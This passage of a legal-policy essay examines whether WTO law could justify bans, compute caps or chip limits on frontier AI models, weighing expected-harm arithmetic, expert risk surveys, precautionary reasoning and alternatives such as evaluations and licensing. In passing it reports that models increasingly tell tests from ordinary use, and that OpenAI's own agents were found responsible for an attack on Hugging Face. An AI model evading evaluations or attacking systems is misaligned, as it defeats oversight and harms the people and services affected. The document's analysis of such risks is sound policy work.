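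A government could close some of these gaps. The trial of novices was too small and its models are out of date, but neither problem is hard to fix. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, instead of fewer than 80, to detect a doubling of the 6.6% success rate with reasonable confidence. A government that ran such a trial with current models before passing Measure B would have better evidence on biological misuse than anyone has now. If the trial showed no effect, the government would learn that before a complainant pointed it out.

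## Can a very small chance of an enormous harm justify a restriction?

A government that cannot show how likely an AI catastrophe is might argue that it doesn't have to, because the harm would be so large that even a tiny chance of it is worth preventing. People usually make this argument by calculating expected harm, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability.

### The arithmetic

A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths. INSERM, whose report was part of the evidence in *EC–Asbestos*, attributed about 1,950 deaths in France in 1996 to asbestos. By this measure, an event that will almost certainly never happen is about four times as bad as a year of actual asbestos deaths in France.

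The comparison works only if the chance is one in a million every year. If it is one in a million over a century, expected deaths fall to 80 a year. The comparison also sets worldwide deaths against deaths in one country. France has about 68 million people, so a yearly chance of one in a million means 68 expected French deaths a year. To match asbestos, the chance would have to be about one in 35,000 a year.

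Nobody knows that the chance is one in a million, either. If it might be anything from one in a billion to one in a hundred, expected deaths run from 8 to 80 million. Averaging over the range doesn't help much, because the result depends almost entirely on the upper limit, which somebody has to guess. If a government divides the range into tenfold bands and treats each as equally likely, the average is about 5 million deaths, with 90% of that coming from the highest band. Lowering the top of the range to one in ten thousand would reduce the average to about 70,000. Australia lost the apples dispute partly because it could not justify an upper limit of this kind.

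The number of deaths is also open to question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) distinguishes the collapse of civilisation from extinction. It argues that a process able to devastate global institutions would need a further mechanism to kill the survivors, because people live all over the world and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. A government that could describe a route to killing at most one person in ten would have to replace 8,000 with 800.

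Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) raises the expected harm by counting future generations. If the Earth could support 10^16 more lives, then cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. On that reasoning, hardly any loss of trade could be too great. The health exceptions cover the protection of human life but do not specify whether that includes people who may be born in a million years, and no panel seems to have addressed the question.

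### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The best-known survey suggests that the chance isn't tiny. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues several times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest round, which uses answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power at 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

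The median had been 5% in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces that round's question, which covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was also 5% in both 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* The doubling since 2023 may exaggerate the change in opinion, since the mean rose by just two points. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers.

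A complainant would quickly find problems with the sample. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about one in ten. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions took the existential threat for granted. Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

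Wording affects the answers. Respondents in the latest round gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even larger gap in an earlier round and warns that surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

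*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how to predict events. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030.

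| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the lowest figure is 800 times one in a million. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at about 2%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%.

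*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and firms carried on as usual. But the study counted a loss of 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

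A respondent should be cautious about citing the AI Impacts figure in its first submission because the figure covers both extinction and disempowerment. An exception for life and health may not cover disempowerment if people still live long, healthy lives but no longer govern themselves. Nobody can multiply the 10% by 8 billion deaths without knowing how many survey participants had deaths in mind. The institute's question fits the health exceptions better because it covers only deaths.

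The survey estimates also share the weakness that defeated Dr Lucier's estimate in the hormones dispute, a lack of supporting research. Most of the 1,580 AI researchers surveyed study how to make systems work, not how civilisations end. Their answers are decent evidence that qualified people take the danger seriously, but they give little support for a probability of 10%. AI Impacts itself warns that even experts may judge unprecedented events badly.

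The low forecasts also have a weakness that helps the respondent. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A complainant that cites such a forecast to show that a ban is unnecessary would be relying on a prediction that governments will regulate.

### Acting without a probability

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said we know too little to estimate the risk.

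Cass Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle is meant for the situation this last group describes. Sunstein, an American law professor, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle forbids everything, because acting and failing to act both carry risks. He kept a narrower version, under which a government may take special measures to prevent an outcome that would be catastrophic and to which nobody can assign a probability.

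The reasoning comes from a decision rule called maximin, under which officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government must either allow the largest AI models or ban them. The worst outcome of allowing them is that everybody dies, and the worst outcome of banning them is, say, 10 million deaths from diseases the models would have helped to cure. Under maximin, officials choose the ban without having to estimate how likely either outcome is.

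In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general and defended it only under certain conditions, one of which is that nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, he thought the choice was hard if prevention would be very costly or would rule out very large gains. He pointed out that a new technology may offer a small chance of a miracle, the opposite of a worst case.

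Maximin also gives no answer when the worst outcomes of both options are equally bad. If a country bans large models, a less careful rival might build a superintelligence first, so the worst outcome of the ban is also that everybody dies. The philosopher Neil Manson made the general point in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). If a merely possible catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, anyone can invent a catastrophe that the precaution itself might cause, so the same principle requires both the precaution and its opposite.

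Bostrom described a similar trap in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a much larger sum. Pascal thinks this extremely unlikely, so the mugger raises the sum until, multiplied by its probability, it exceeds the value of the wallet. In a trade dispute, a government that wanted to keep out a foreign product could similarly answer every doubt about likelihood by claiming that the possible disaster was bigger. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) lists protectionism among the things the precautionary principle could be used to justify.

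Critics of the AI warnings make this objection in terms of evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told reporters in September 2026 that scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they start to resemble religious ones. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports her remark and one by Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who compared making a killer virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. Xing's objection is more useful to a panel because it concerns a particular step that somebody could test.

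Defenders of precaution usually respond by limiting which possible disasters count. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), allowed maximin reasoning only where probabilities are unreliable, the people deciding have little to lose by playing safe, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, and the threats are realistic. The last condition excludes far-fetched threats like that of Pascal's mugger, but officials still need some evidence to call a threat realistic. A ban on the best AI models would also be hard to justify under the second condition.

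The German Constitutional Court faced the extreme version of the argument in 2010, when a woman wanted Germany to intervene against experiments at CERN's particle collider near Geneva. She feared they could create black holes that would destroy the Earth. The court refused to hear her complaint because even a harm of that size did not excuse her from showing an at least conceivable connection between the experiments and the disaster, and general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. She was trying to force a government to act, whereas a WTO respondent is defending its own decision to act. The court's test was also low enough for most AI warnings to pass.

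### The price of caution in lives

John McGinnis, one of the critics Druzin and colleagues discuss, thinks uncertainty counts against regulation because AI's benefits are close to certain and the threat is not. He had already argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that governments could not enforce a ban across borders and would do better to support the development of safe AI.

The same multiplication can also count against a ban. About 60 million people die each year. If the yearly chance that AI kills everybody is one in a million, a ban that removed the danger completely would save 8,000 expected lives a year. The ban would lead to more deaths than it prevented if the banned models could have prevented more than one in every 7,500 deaths. If the yearly chance is one in a thousand, the models would have to prevent more than one death in eight, which is far harder to believe. So McGinnis's argument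 is strong if catastrophe is very improbable and weak if the median expert on the institute's panel is roughly right about rapid progress.

The history of drug approval shows how hard it is to count the harm that restrictions cause. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell criticised American regulators for approving drugs later than the British did, and estimated that one heart drug, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Britain had approved practolol, but withdrew it from general use after it damaged patients' eyes and abdominal organs. Other drugs of the same type proved safe and saved many lives, so the episode partly supported both Wardell and the regulators.

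A complainant would also have to narrow McGinnis's word "certain" before using it. The benefits of AI as a whole may be close to certain, but Measure A would still allow the sale of every model below 10^26 operations. The complainant would need evidence of treatments that only the larger models could deliver. Without that evidence, it would be comparing one speculative number with another.

Defenders of a ban add that a delay only postpones a cure, while extinction is permanent. That is true for humanity as a whole, but a patient who dies during the delay never gets the cure. Researchers who fear catastrophe also do not all want to slow down. Portfolio reports that in the latest round of the AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents would have been most optimistic about the next five years with faster progress, 34% with slower progress and 29% with the current pace.

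### How much magnitude counts in WTO law

WTO law lets each government decide how much risk it will tolerate. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in September 2026, reported that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. A government could adopt that view, or a far more cautious one, and a panel could not overrule the choice.

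The size of the harm then matters in several ways. In *Korea–Various Measures on Beef* (2000), the Appellate Body said that the more vital the interest a measure protects, the easier it is to accept the measure as necessary, and no interest is more vital than survival. The passage in *EC–Hormones* about prudence in the face of irreversible harm allows a panel to consider the size of the harm when it weighs the evidence. The agreement on product standards requires panels to take account of "the risks non-fulfilment would create", and in *US–COOL* (2012) the Appellate Body read this as including the gravity of the consequences if the measure's aim were not met.

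Australian biosecurity officials, in the scheme they applied to New Zealand apples, rate likelihood and consequences separately and read the overall risk from a grid. A negligible likelihood of extreme consequences counts as a "very low" risk, which Australia accepts without extra protection. More severe consequences raise the rating only up to a limit, whereas multiplying likelihood by consequences would let it rise indefinitely.

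No ruling found so far has let the size of a harm make up for missing evidence that it could happen, but no tribunal has had to decide the point. Panels and the Appellate Body have rejected measures where the evidence was thin and the feared harm was serious but limited, such as cancers from beef or blight in orchards. They accepted the asbestos ban, where the harm was grave and the evidence strong. No WTO respondent has yet defended a measure against a threat to everybody with little evidence of how likely that threat is.

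A complainant would still say that the question is closed. A government must show that a risk exists before a panel weighs anything, and the Appellate Body has never relaxed that requirement because the harm was worse. It could have done so in *EC–Hormones*, where the feared harm was death, but it ruled against the ban in the same report that contains its sentence about prudence and life-ending damage. An exception for enormous harms would also help governments that invent disasters, because a larger imaginary disaster would make a measure easier to justify.

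The respondent's best argument begins with the Appellate Body's refusal to set any minimum probability. If a very small chance can support a measure, only the size of the harm can make that measure worthwhile. The health exceptions also lack the SPS Agreement's wording on pests and diseases, which is the source of the duty to evaluate likelihood. The sentence about prudence concerns whether evidence is sufficient, and it would have no effect if a panel needed as much evidence for a danger of extinction as for a danger of rashes. A government could repeal a beef ban that proved mistaken, but nobody could correct a mistake that led to extinction.

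The respondent is right that there is a gap, but it does not help a government whose only argument is a small probability multiplied by an enormous harm. The Appellate Body excluded theoretical uncertainty without any exception for large harms, and a probability assumed only to complete a calculation is theoretical uncertainty. It is still undecided how much evidence of likelihood a panel should demand from a government that has some. Here the case for a sliding scale seems stronger, because it gives the prudence passage a function and still requires the government to identify a mechanism and support it.

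A sliding scale would help the biological half of Measure B most. Anthropic has already judged that named models could help someone make a known weapon, and the deaths that might follow would excuse some doubt about how often anyone would try. It would help Measure A much less. Eight billion lives are at stake whether a government draws its line at 10^21, 10^24 or 10^26 operations, so the size of the harm cannot explain why models above the line are more dangerous than those below it.

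## Can a cap or ban be "necessary" when its benefit cannot be measured?

Even after a government persuades a panel that the largest AI models pose a real danger, it must show that its measure is "necessary" to protect people from that danger. That requires some proof that the measure helps, which is hard to provide when the harm has never happened. If no catastrophe follows a ban, nobody can tell whether the ban prevented one.

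### What a panel weighs

In *Korea–Various Measures on Beef*, the Appellate Body read "necessary" as much closer to being indispensable to an aim than to merely contributing to it. A panel weighs the importance of the interest, the measure's contribution to its aim, and the measure's effect on trade. If the measure passes, the panel compares it with less restrictive alternatives, which the complainant has to propose. The respondent can defeat an alternative by showing that it would not reach the chosen level of protection or is not reasonably available, for instance because it would be prohibitively expensive.

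For Measures A and B, the importance of the interest and the effect on trade are easy to judge. The measures aim to prevent mass death, and few rules restrict trade more than those that take a product off the market. The outcome of a dispute would depend on how much the measures contribute to that aim and whether less trade-restrictive alternatives are available.

### Brazil's waste tyres

The leading case on contribution is *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007). Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres (used tyres with a new tread) because piles of waste tyres catch fire and breed mosquitoes that spread dengue and malaria. The European Communities complained that the panel had upheld the ban without calculating how many waste tyres it prevented. They argued that because the danger was so indirect, the panel should have examined what the ban achieved especially carefully.

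The panel had inferred the ban's benefit through a series of steps. Drivers who could not buy imported retreads would buy either Brazilian retreads or new tyres, which last longer and can be retreaded later. Brazilian firms would make their retreads from tyres already in the country, which would otherwise have become waste after one life. The panel then checked these steps against the evidence and found that Brazil had the capacity to retread its own used tyres, that firms were already retreading at least some of them, and that new tyres sold in Brazil met standards that made retreading possible.

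The WTO Appellate Body accepted this method, though it said estimates would have strengthened the findings. It held that a panel will find it difficult to call an import ban necessary unless the ban is "apt to make a material contribution" to its aim. It rejected Brazil's argument that a government trying to reduce a risk as far as possible could defend even a ban with a marginal effect.

The Appellate Body then described how a government can prove a material contribution. The government can use data about the past or present, quantitative projections, or qualitative reasoning from hypotheses that it has tested and supported with enough evidence. Projections and qualitative reasoning matter where results take time to appear, and the Appellate Body gave climate measures and the prevention of diseases that develop slowly as examples.

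### A harm that nobody can observe

A later dispute concerned European Union limits on crop-based fuels. The EU requires a share of renewable energy in transport, but it limited how far fuels made from food crops could count towards the target and decided to phase out palm oil fuel by 2030. It feared that when fuel crops take over farmland, farmers elsewhere may clear forest to grow the missing food, which releases greenhouse gases. Malaysia objected that nobody can observe or measure this effect, known as indirect land-use change.

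The WTO panel in *EU–Palm Oil (Malaysia)* (2024) distinguished the existence of a risk from the ability to measure its effects. Because farmland is limited and demand for food is growing, extra demand for fuel crops is likely to push some farming onto new land. The panel asked only whether the EU had "a reasonable basis" for its conclusion, and found that it did, although models of the emissions gave widely varying results. The panel also accepted that nobody could quantify the contribution of the EU's limit, but found the limit apt to make a material contribution because it was designed to reduce European demand for the fuel.

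That analysis was made under the agreement on product standards, where the complainant has the burden of proof. But the panel also found the palm oil restrictions "necessary" under GATT Article XX(b), where the burden is on the respondent. It observed that whenever a panel or the Appellate Body had found a measure apt to make a material contribution, it had preliminarily concluded that the measure was necessary. So once a respondent proves contribution, the rest of the argument will probably be about alternatives.

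The palm oil ruling is of limited help with AI. In that case, farmers were known to clear forests, and only the share due to European fuel could not be measured. With AI, nobody has observed the final steps to mass death. A respondent could use the ruling to excuse an unmeasured benefit, but only after showing by other evidence that the danger was real.

### What ten quiet years would prove

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without a ban and 0.5% with one, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% without the ban and 95% with it. Because these chances are so close, a panel could learn almost nothing about the ban's effect from ten years without a catastrophe, even though the ban had halved the annual risk.

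Past data therefore cannot prove that a cap or ban contributes to its goal. A government could use projections, but they need a starting probability, and if it invents one, that number may be faulted, as Australia's apple figures were. The remaining option is to reason from tested hypotheses.

Brazil's tyre case suggests how to choose a measurable aim. The panel had already found that waste tyres were dangerous, so it asked whether the ban would reduce the number of waste tyres, not how many people had avoided dengue. A government could likewise define its aim as keeping models with a specified dangerous ability from the public, and then measure how many people can still get one. Officials can test that within months, even though they cannot tell whether the ban has prevented a catastrophe.

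For Measure A, the main hypotheses would be that models above 10^26 operations are more dangerous than those below, that the difference will last as long as the measure does, and that people will not use the same models from abroad.

### Why regulators count operations

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains why governments use training compute as a proxy. Regulating what a model can do would be more direct, but developers often learn this only after training, when somebody might already be able to steal the model. Compute is known in advance, and using it also keeps the burden on a few very large companies, since only they can afford the biggest training runs.

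This is a good reason to regulate training. It is a weaker reason to ban supply, because officials can test the model itself by the time a firm offers it to customers. A complainant would say that Measure A uses a proxy at the one stage where it is no longer needed. The respondent would have to answer that tests can miss dangerous abilities. This is partly true, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use.

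The proxy is also both too broad and too narrow. Measure A covers any model above the threshold, so it would ban an enormous weather model that could not help anyone make a weapon but allow a smaller model trained specifically on virology.

### How fast a cap goes out of date

A compute limit weakens as developers find ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a constant factor each year, the number of years it takes to fall tenfold is the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of that factor. A cap of 10^26 operations would keep an ability that takes 10^27 operations today off the market for that long.

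| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the ability fits under the cap |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 |
| Threefold | 2.1 |
| Fourfold | 1.7 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 |

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the yearly reduction had grown to about fourfold. Threefold is therefore close to the best published estimate, and sixfold is slightly above its range.

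These estimates have limits as evidence. Ho and colleagues measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text in two standard collections. Nobody has measured how fast the compute needed to help with a biological weapon is falling, and it could be falling faster or slower than the compute needed to predict text. Amodei's number is an informed guess, and his company sells AI models.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training, for example by giving it tools or better instructions, or by training it a little more on chosen tasks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most improved results on the relevant benchmark by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and further training typically cost less than 1% of the original. If a fivefold gain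 carried over to the dangerous ability, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could do what otherwise takes 10^27. If the compute needed then fell threefold a year, a model trained within the cap could have that ability after about seven and a half months.

A developer could also train a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model might be legal to sell in the respondent's market even though it had acquired many of the capabilities of the banned large model.

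### Lowering the cap

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap every year, as the annual reviews in Miotti's draft treaty would allow. A cap of 10^26 would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two to keep up with a threefold yearly fall.

Lowering the cap over time would eventually ban old models that are no more dangerous than before. Belfield gives the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the falling cap would reach it after about a year and a half. A panel could easily find that this part of the ban contributed nothing. The government could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each year, so that a model stayed subject to the limit for the year it was trained.

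According to Belfield, governments mostly use the 10^26 threshold to decide which developers deserve extra scrutiny, and they intend to raise it over time so that it covers only a few of the newest systems. Raising it makes sense for reporting duties, where the aim is to save effort. But if the threshold marks the point at which a model is too dangerous to sell, raising it would allow increasingly dangerous models onto the market. A respondent that borrowed the figure from a reporting law would have to explain why it also suited a ban.

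A government that never revised its cap would risk losing a WTO case even if the panel thought the original measure necessary. A WTO panel found that the EU's palm oil rules satisfied Article XX(b) but failed the opening clause of Article XX, because the EU had not reviewed in time the data it used to decide which fuels were high-risk, and because its procedure for certifying individual batches as low-risk was deficient. One panel member would also have called the measure a disguised restriction on trade. A parallel ruling on Indonesia's complaint also largely favoured the EU but found faults in how it had prepared and administered the rules, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO favours EU over Indonesia on palm oil restrictions* (2025).

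An outdated compute cap could lead to the same result. If smaller domestic models became as capable as the large foreign ones the cap was designed around, the cap would treat equally dangerous products differently. If the law let developers prove that a particular large model was safe, the procedure for doing so would have to work.

### Models on servers abroad

Measure A would stop firms from supplying large models in the respondent's country, but the models would still run in data centres elsewhere. Some residents would reach them by disguising their location or using intermediaries like the one in Anthropic's chikungunya case. If a developer has published the weights, anyone can download them.

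A respondent would cite the palm oil panel, which held that a measure can make a material contribution even if it addresses only a small part of a worldwide problem. The panel said that one country's measure against climate change cannot be judged by quantifying its global effect.

The comparison with climate change is flawed, though. Every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air reduces warming a little, whatever other countries do. One model that escapes control, or one engineered virus, could kill people everywhere, including in countries that had banned the model. If 20 countries sell a dangerous model and one stops, an attacker can still get it from the other 19, and people in the country that stopped are almost as exposed as before.

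The respondent's better argument is that a ban would make it harder for people inside the country to misuse the model, and easier to notice those who evade the block. A large economy could add that closing its market leaves developers less money to pay for bigger models. Both claims can be tested, the first by checking how easily ordinary people get around the block. The danger of loss of control starts on the developer's own computers, so a supply ban in one country seems unlikely to make a material contribution to preventing it unless that country is a very large customer or other countries join the ban.

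### A and B against a cap on chips

Measure B avoids most of the trouble with thresholds because it defines the models it covers by their dangerous capabilities. If a small model becomes able to help with mass-casualty weapons, Measure B covers it from the day the government makes that finding. Its contribution depends on how good the government's tests are and how quickly officials run them. It shares Measure A's weakness over models hosted abroad.

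Measure C doesn't depend on what any model can do, and its effect is unusually easy to calculate. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Sixteen of them, the limit Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored sites, would perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year of running continuously, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take them about 200 years.

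That figure assumes that a developer can't combine sites. Belfield's case for governing AI through compute assumes that the biggest training runs need huge concentrations of chips, and he accepts that advances in distributed training or large algorithmic improvements would weaken it. If developers learned to train efficiently across 200 buildings, the 200 years would shrink to one. Measure C also limits the number of chips, so it loosens whenever a manufacturer makes a faster one. The government could fix this by limiting total computing power instead.

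Measure C can make a material contribution at home, but in a country with few large data centres it would have little to limit. There it would resemble a ban with only a marginal effect, the kind of ban that Brazil argued, without success, could be justified in principle.

### Would safeguards do the same job?

The complainant would then propose alternatives. In *EC–Asbestos*, "controlled use" failed because it left people exposed to the risk that France wanted to halt. In the tyres dispute, the European Communities suggested controlled landfills and stockpiles, but the Appellate Body upheld the panel's rejection of both because the evidence showed that they carried similar risks. Recycling failed because it was too expensive to handle more than a limited number of tyres.

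For AI, the complainant would probably propose the following safeguards, and the record of 2026 gives both sides something to cite.

**Pre-release evaluation** has caught at least one problem in time, since OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. But without a law, the developer decides what to do about the results. Tests can also miss problems, and running them can be dangerous, since the attack on Hugging Face began inside one.

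That last point resembles the leaking landfill, but it doesn't help Measure A much. Measure A bans supply, so foreign developers would keep training and testing large models as before. A panel compares the risks of the alternative with those of the measure, and the danger of a badly run test would exist under both.

**Outside audits** add independence, as when METR tested Opus 5.5. But an audit before release is still an evaluation, with the same blind spots.

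Monitoring works best against slow misuse. Anthropic's filters had weeks to detect the scientist who was planning work on bird flu. But OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to conclude that its own agents were responsible. A government that feared a rapid loss of control could reasonably say that a week is too long.

**Restricted access** means selling the most capable models only to customers whom the developer has vetted, as Anthropic already does with Mythos 5.1. For most of the public this has the same effect as a ban, but a hospital or a university laboratory could still buy the model. The relay platform in the chikungunya case shows that people will try to evade such limits, but a government could apply the same rule to the more permissive models that the platform fell back on.

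**Licensing** would give these safeguards legal force. Belfield suggests that the largest training runs could eventually need regulators' approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments do, and that regulators could keep a model off the market until independent tests showed it was acceptably safe. A licence can protect people as well as a ban does, provided the regulator can recognise a dangerous model.

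That condition affects Measures A and B differently. Measure B relies on officials to find the dangerous models, so a government could hardly defend it while arguing that officials cannot find them. The government could argue, though, that a positive test result is more trustworthy than a negative one. If a model helps a tester design a weapon, it has that ability, but if it doesn't help, the tester may have asked in the wrong way. This is a sound reason to ban models that tests show to be dangerous without trusting every model that passes.

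The complainant's best alternative to Measure B is restricted access, because Measure B forbids even careful customers to use the model. The government would have to show that a real danger remains from vetted customers or from thieves who steal the model from them. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels, the third of which is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company yet met that level. But Measure B would not prevent theft of the model from its developer abroad.

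As an alternative to Measure A, the complainant would propose requiring a licence to sell models above 10^26 operations, granting licences only after outside tests, and allowing vetted access to models that fail some of them. The panel in the tyres case considered the alternatives together as well as singly. With this package available, Measure A would probably not be necessary against any danger that tests can detect. The respondent could still argue that models have abilities that tests miss, but it would need evidence that models above Measure A's threshold have more of them than models below it, and no such evidence seems to exist.

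Measure C has the most awkward problem, because the text it resembles, by Scher and colleagues, contains an alternative to a ban: it would allow large numbers of chips in monitored facilities. Belfield also describes audits and regular usage reports for the largest data centres, and mentions a proposal to send random chips a cryptographic challenge that they could not answer in time if they were being used for a secret training run. A complainant would ask why the government must ban what it could inspect. The government could fairly reply that the alternative is "merely theoretical" for now, because nobody has built such a system at scale.

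### When the alternatives are already law

The respondent could use the tyres ruling to answer several of these proposals at once. Brazil already banned imported used tyres and made manufacturers and importers of new tyres dispose of five waste tyres for every four new ones they sold. When the European Communities proposed better enforcement of these rules, the Appellate Body held that the rules complemented the challenged import ban and could not replace it, because removing one part would weaken the whole policy.

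A government that already required evaluations, audits and monitoring could describe its ban as one part of a comprehensive policy too. This gives governments a reason to adopt the milder rules first, which is sensible in any case. It also lets a government make its ban harder to challenge by passing more related laws. But an exporter might fairly ask what the ban adds once the other rules are working. Brazil could answer that its disposal scheme dealt mainly with tyres that had already become waste, and that its ban on used tyres did not cover retreads made abroad.

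The respondent might also argue that it lacks expertise. The Appellate Body accepted that a country's capacity to use costly or technically advanced methods is relevant. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities takes specialists whom few governments employ. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that companies' incentives do not match the public interest.

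But the conclusion of Schuett and colleagues helps the complainant. They warn that specific rules can quickly become outdated, and recommend starting mainly with broad principles for safe development, closely supervised by regulators and third parties, while governments urgently build their own capacity. A small country could also rely on tests by the UK AI Security Institute or another government. Lack of expertise is a good argument for a temporary ban while a country hires testers, but a poor argument for a permanent ban if it is not hiring any.

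### Tolerating the same danger at home

A respondent that aims at near-zero risk can expect the complainant to look for similar risks that the respondent accepts. The SPS Agreement forbids arbitrary differences in protection against similar risks, and Australia breached this rule by banning salmon while allowing in bait herring. The health exceptions contain no such rule, so a complainant has to argue inconsistency on other grounds.

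One way to judge whether a measure is necessary is to look for alternatives. Weiler and Cho (2006), in *The Law of Regional Economic Integration in the American Hemisphere*, reproduce the 1990 GATT panel ruling on Thailand's cigarette import restrictions. Thailand argued that foreign companies' marketing would tempt more people to smoke, but its state monopoly went on selling Thai brands. The panel found the restrictions unnecessary because Thailand could have controlled smoking with measures that applied to all cigarettes, such as a ban on advertising. A country that blocked foreign AI models while selling equally capable ones of its own would lose for the same reason.

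The Appellate Body made a similar comparison in the Korean beef case. *WTO Unit 8 General Exceptions* (2017) recounts that Korea made retailers sell imported beef in separate shops, under a sign reading "Specialized Imported Beef Store". Korea said that this stopped shopkeepers from passing off imported beef as the more expensive Korean kind. The Appellate Body noted that Korea relied on ordinary inspections and fines against comparable frauds, and it was not persuaded that the same methods would fail for beef. If a government lets firms sell models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations under a system of tests and monitoring, a complainant will say that the government evidently considers that system good enough.

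A government can still ban some sources of a risk without banning all of them. Brazil aimed to reduce the risks of waste tyres "to the maximum extent possible", even though its own drivers went on producing such waste. The Appellate Body accepted that aim and the ban that served it. A respondent would do better with wording like Brazil's than with a claim to near-zero risk, which a complainant could contradict by pointing to a capable model on sale in the same country.

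The second route is the opening clause of the health exceptions, which is where Brazil lost. It had exempted remoulded tyres, a type of retread, from its partners in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, because a Mercosur tribunal had ruled against the ban. The panel excused this because few tyres came in under the exemption. The Appellate Body reversed the panel, holding that the reason for treating countries differently must relate to the measure's aim. Complying with the tribunal's ruling was unrelated to preventing mosquito-borne disease, and the exemption worked against the ban's purpose "to however small a degree". Similarly, in *EC–Seal Products*, as Conconi and Voon describe, the Appellate Body found Europe's restrictions on seal products provisionally necessary to protect public morals, but not justified under the opening clause.

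Governments writing an AI ban will also want exemptions, perhaps for their armed forces, models already in use, or the products of friendly countries. An exemption for research in secure laboratories relates to the danger, because fewer people can misuse a model there. An exemption for models already on sale is harder to defend if they are as capable as the banned ones. Exempting countries only because they are allies would repeat Brazil's mistake, even if hardly anyone used their models. A government could instead exempt models from any country whose regulator applies equivalent tests, as long as the United States and China could qualify on the same terms.

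## How would a dispute over such a rule be argued, and who would decide it?

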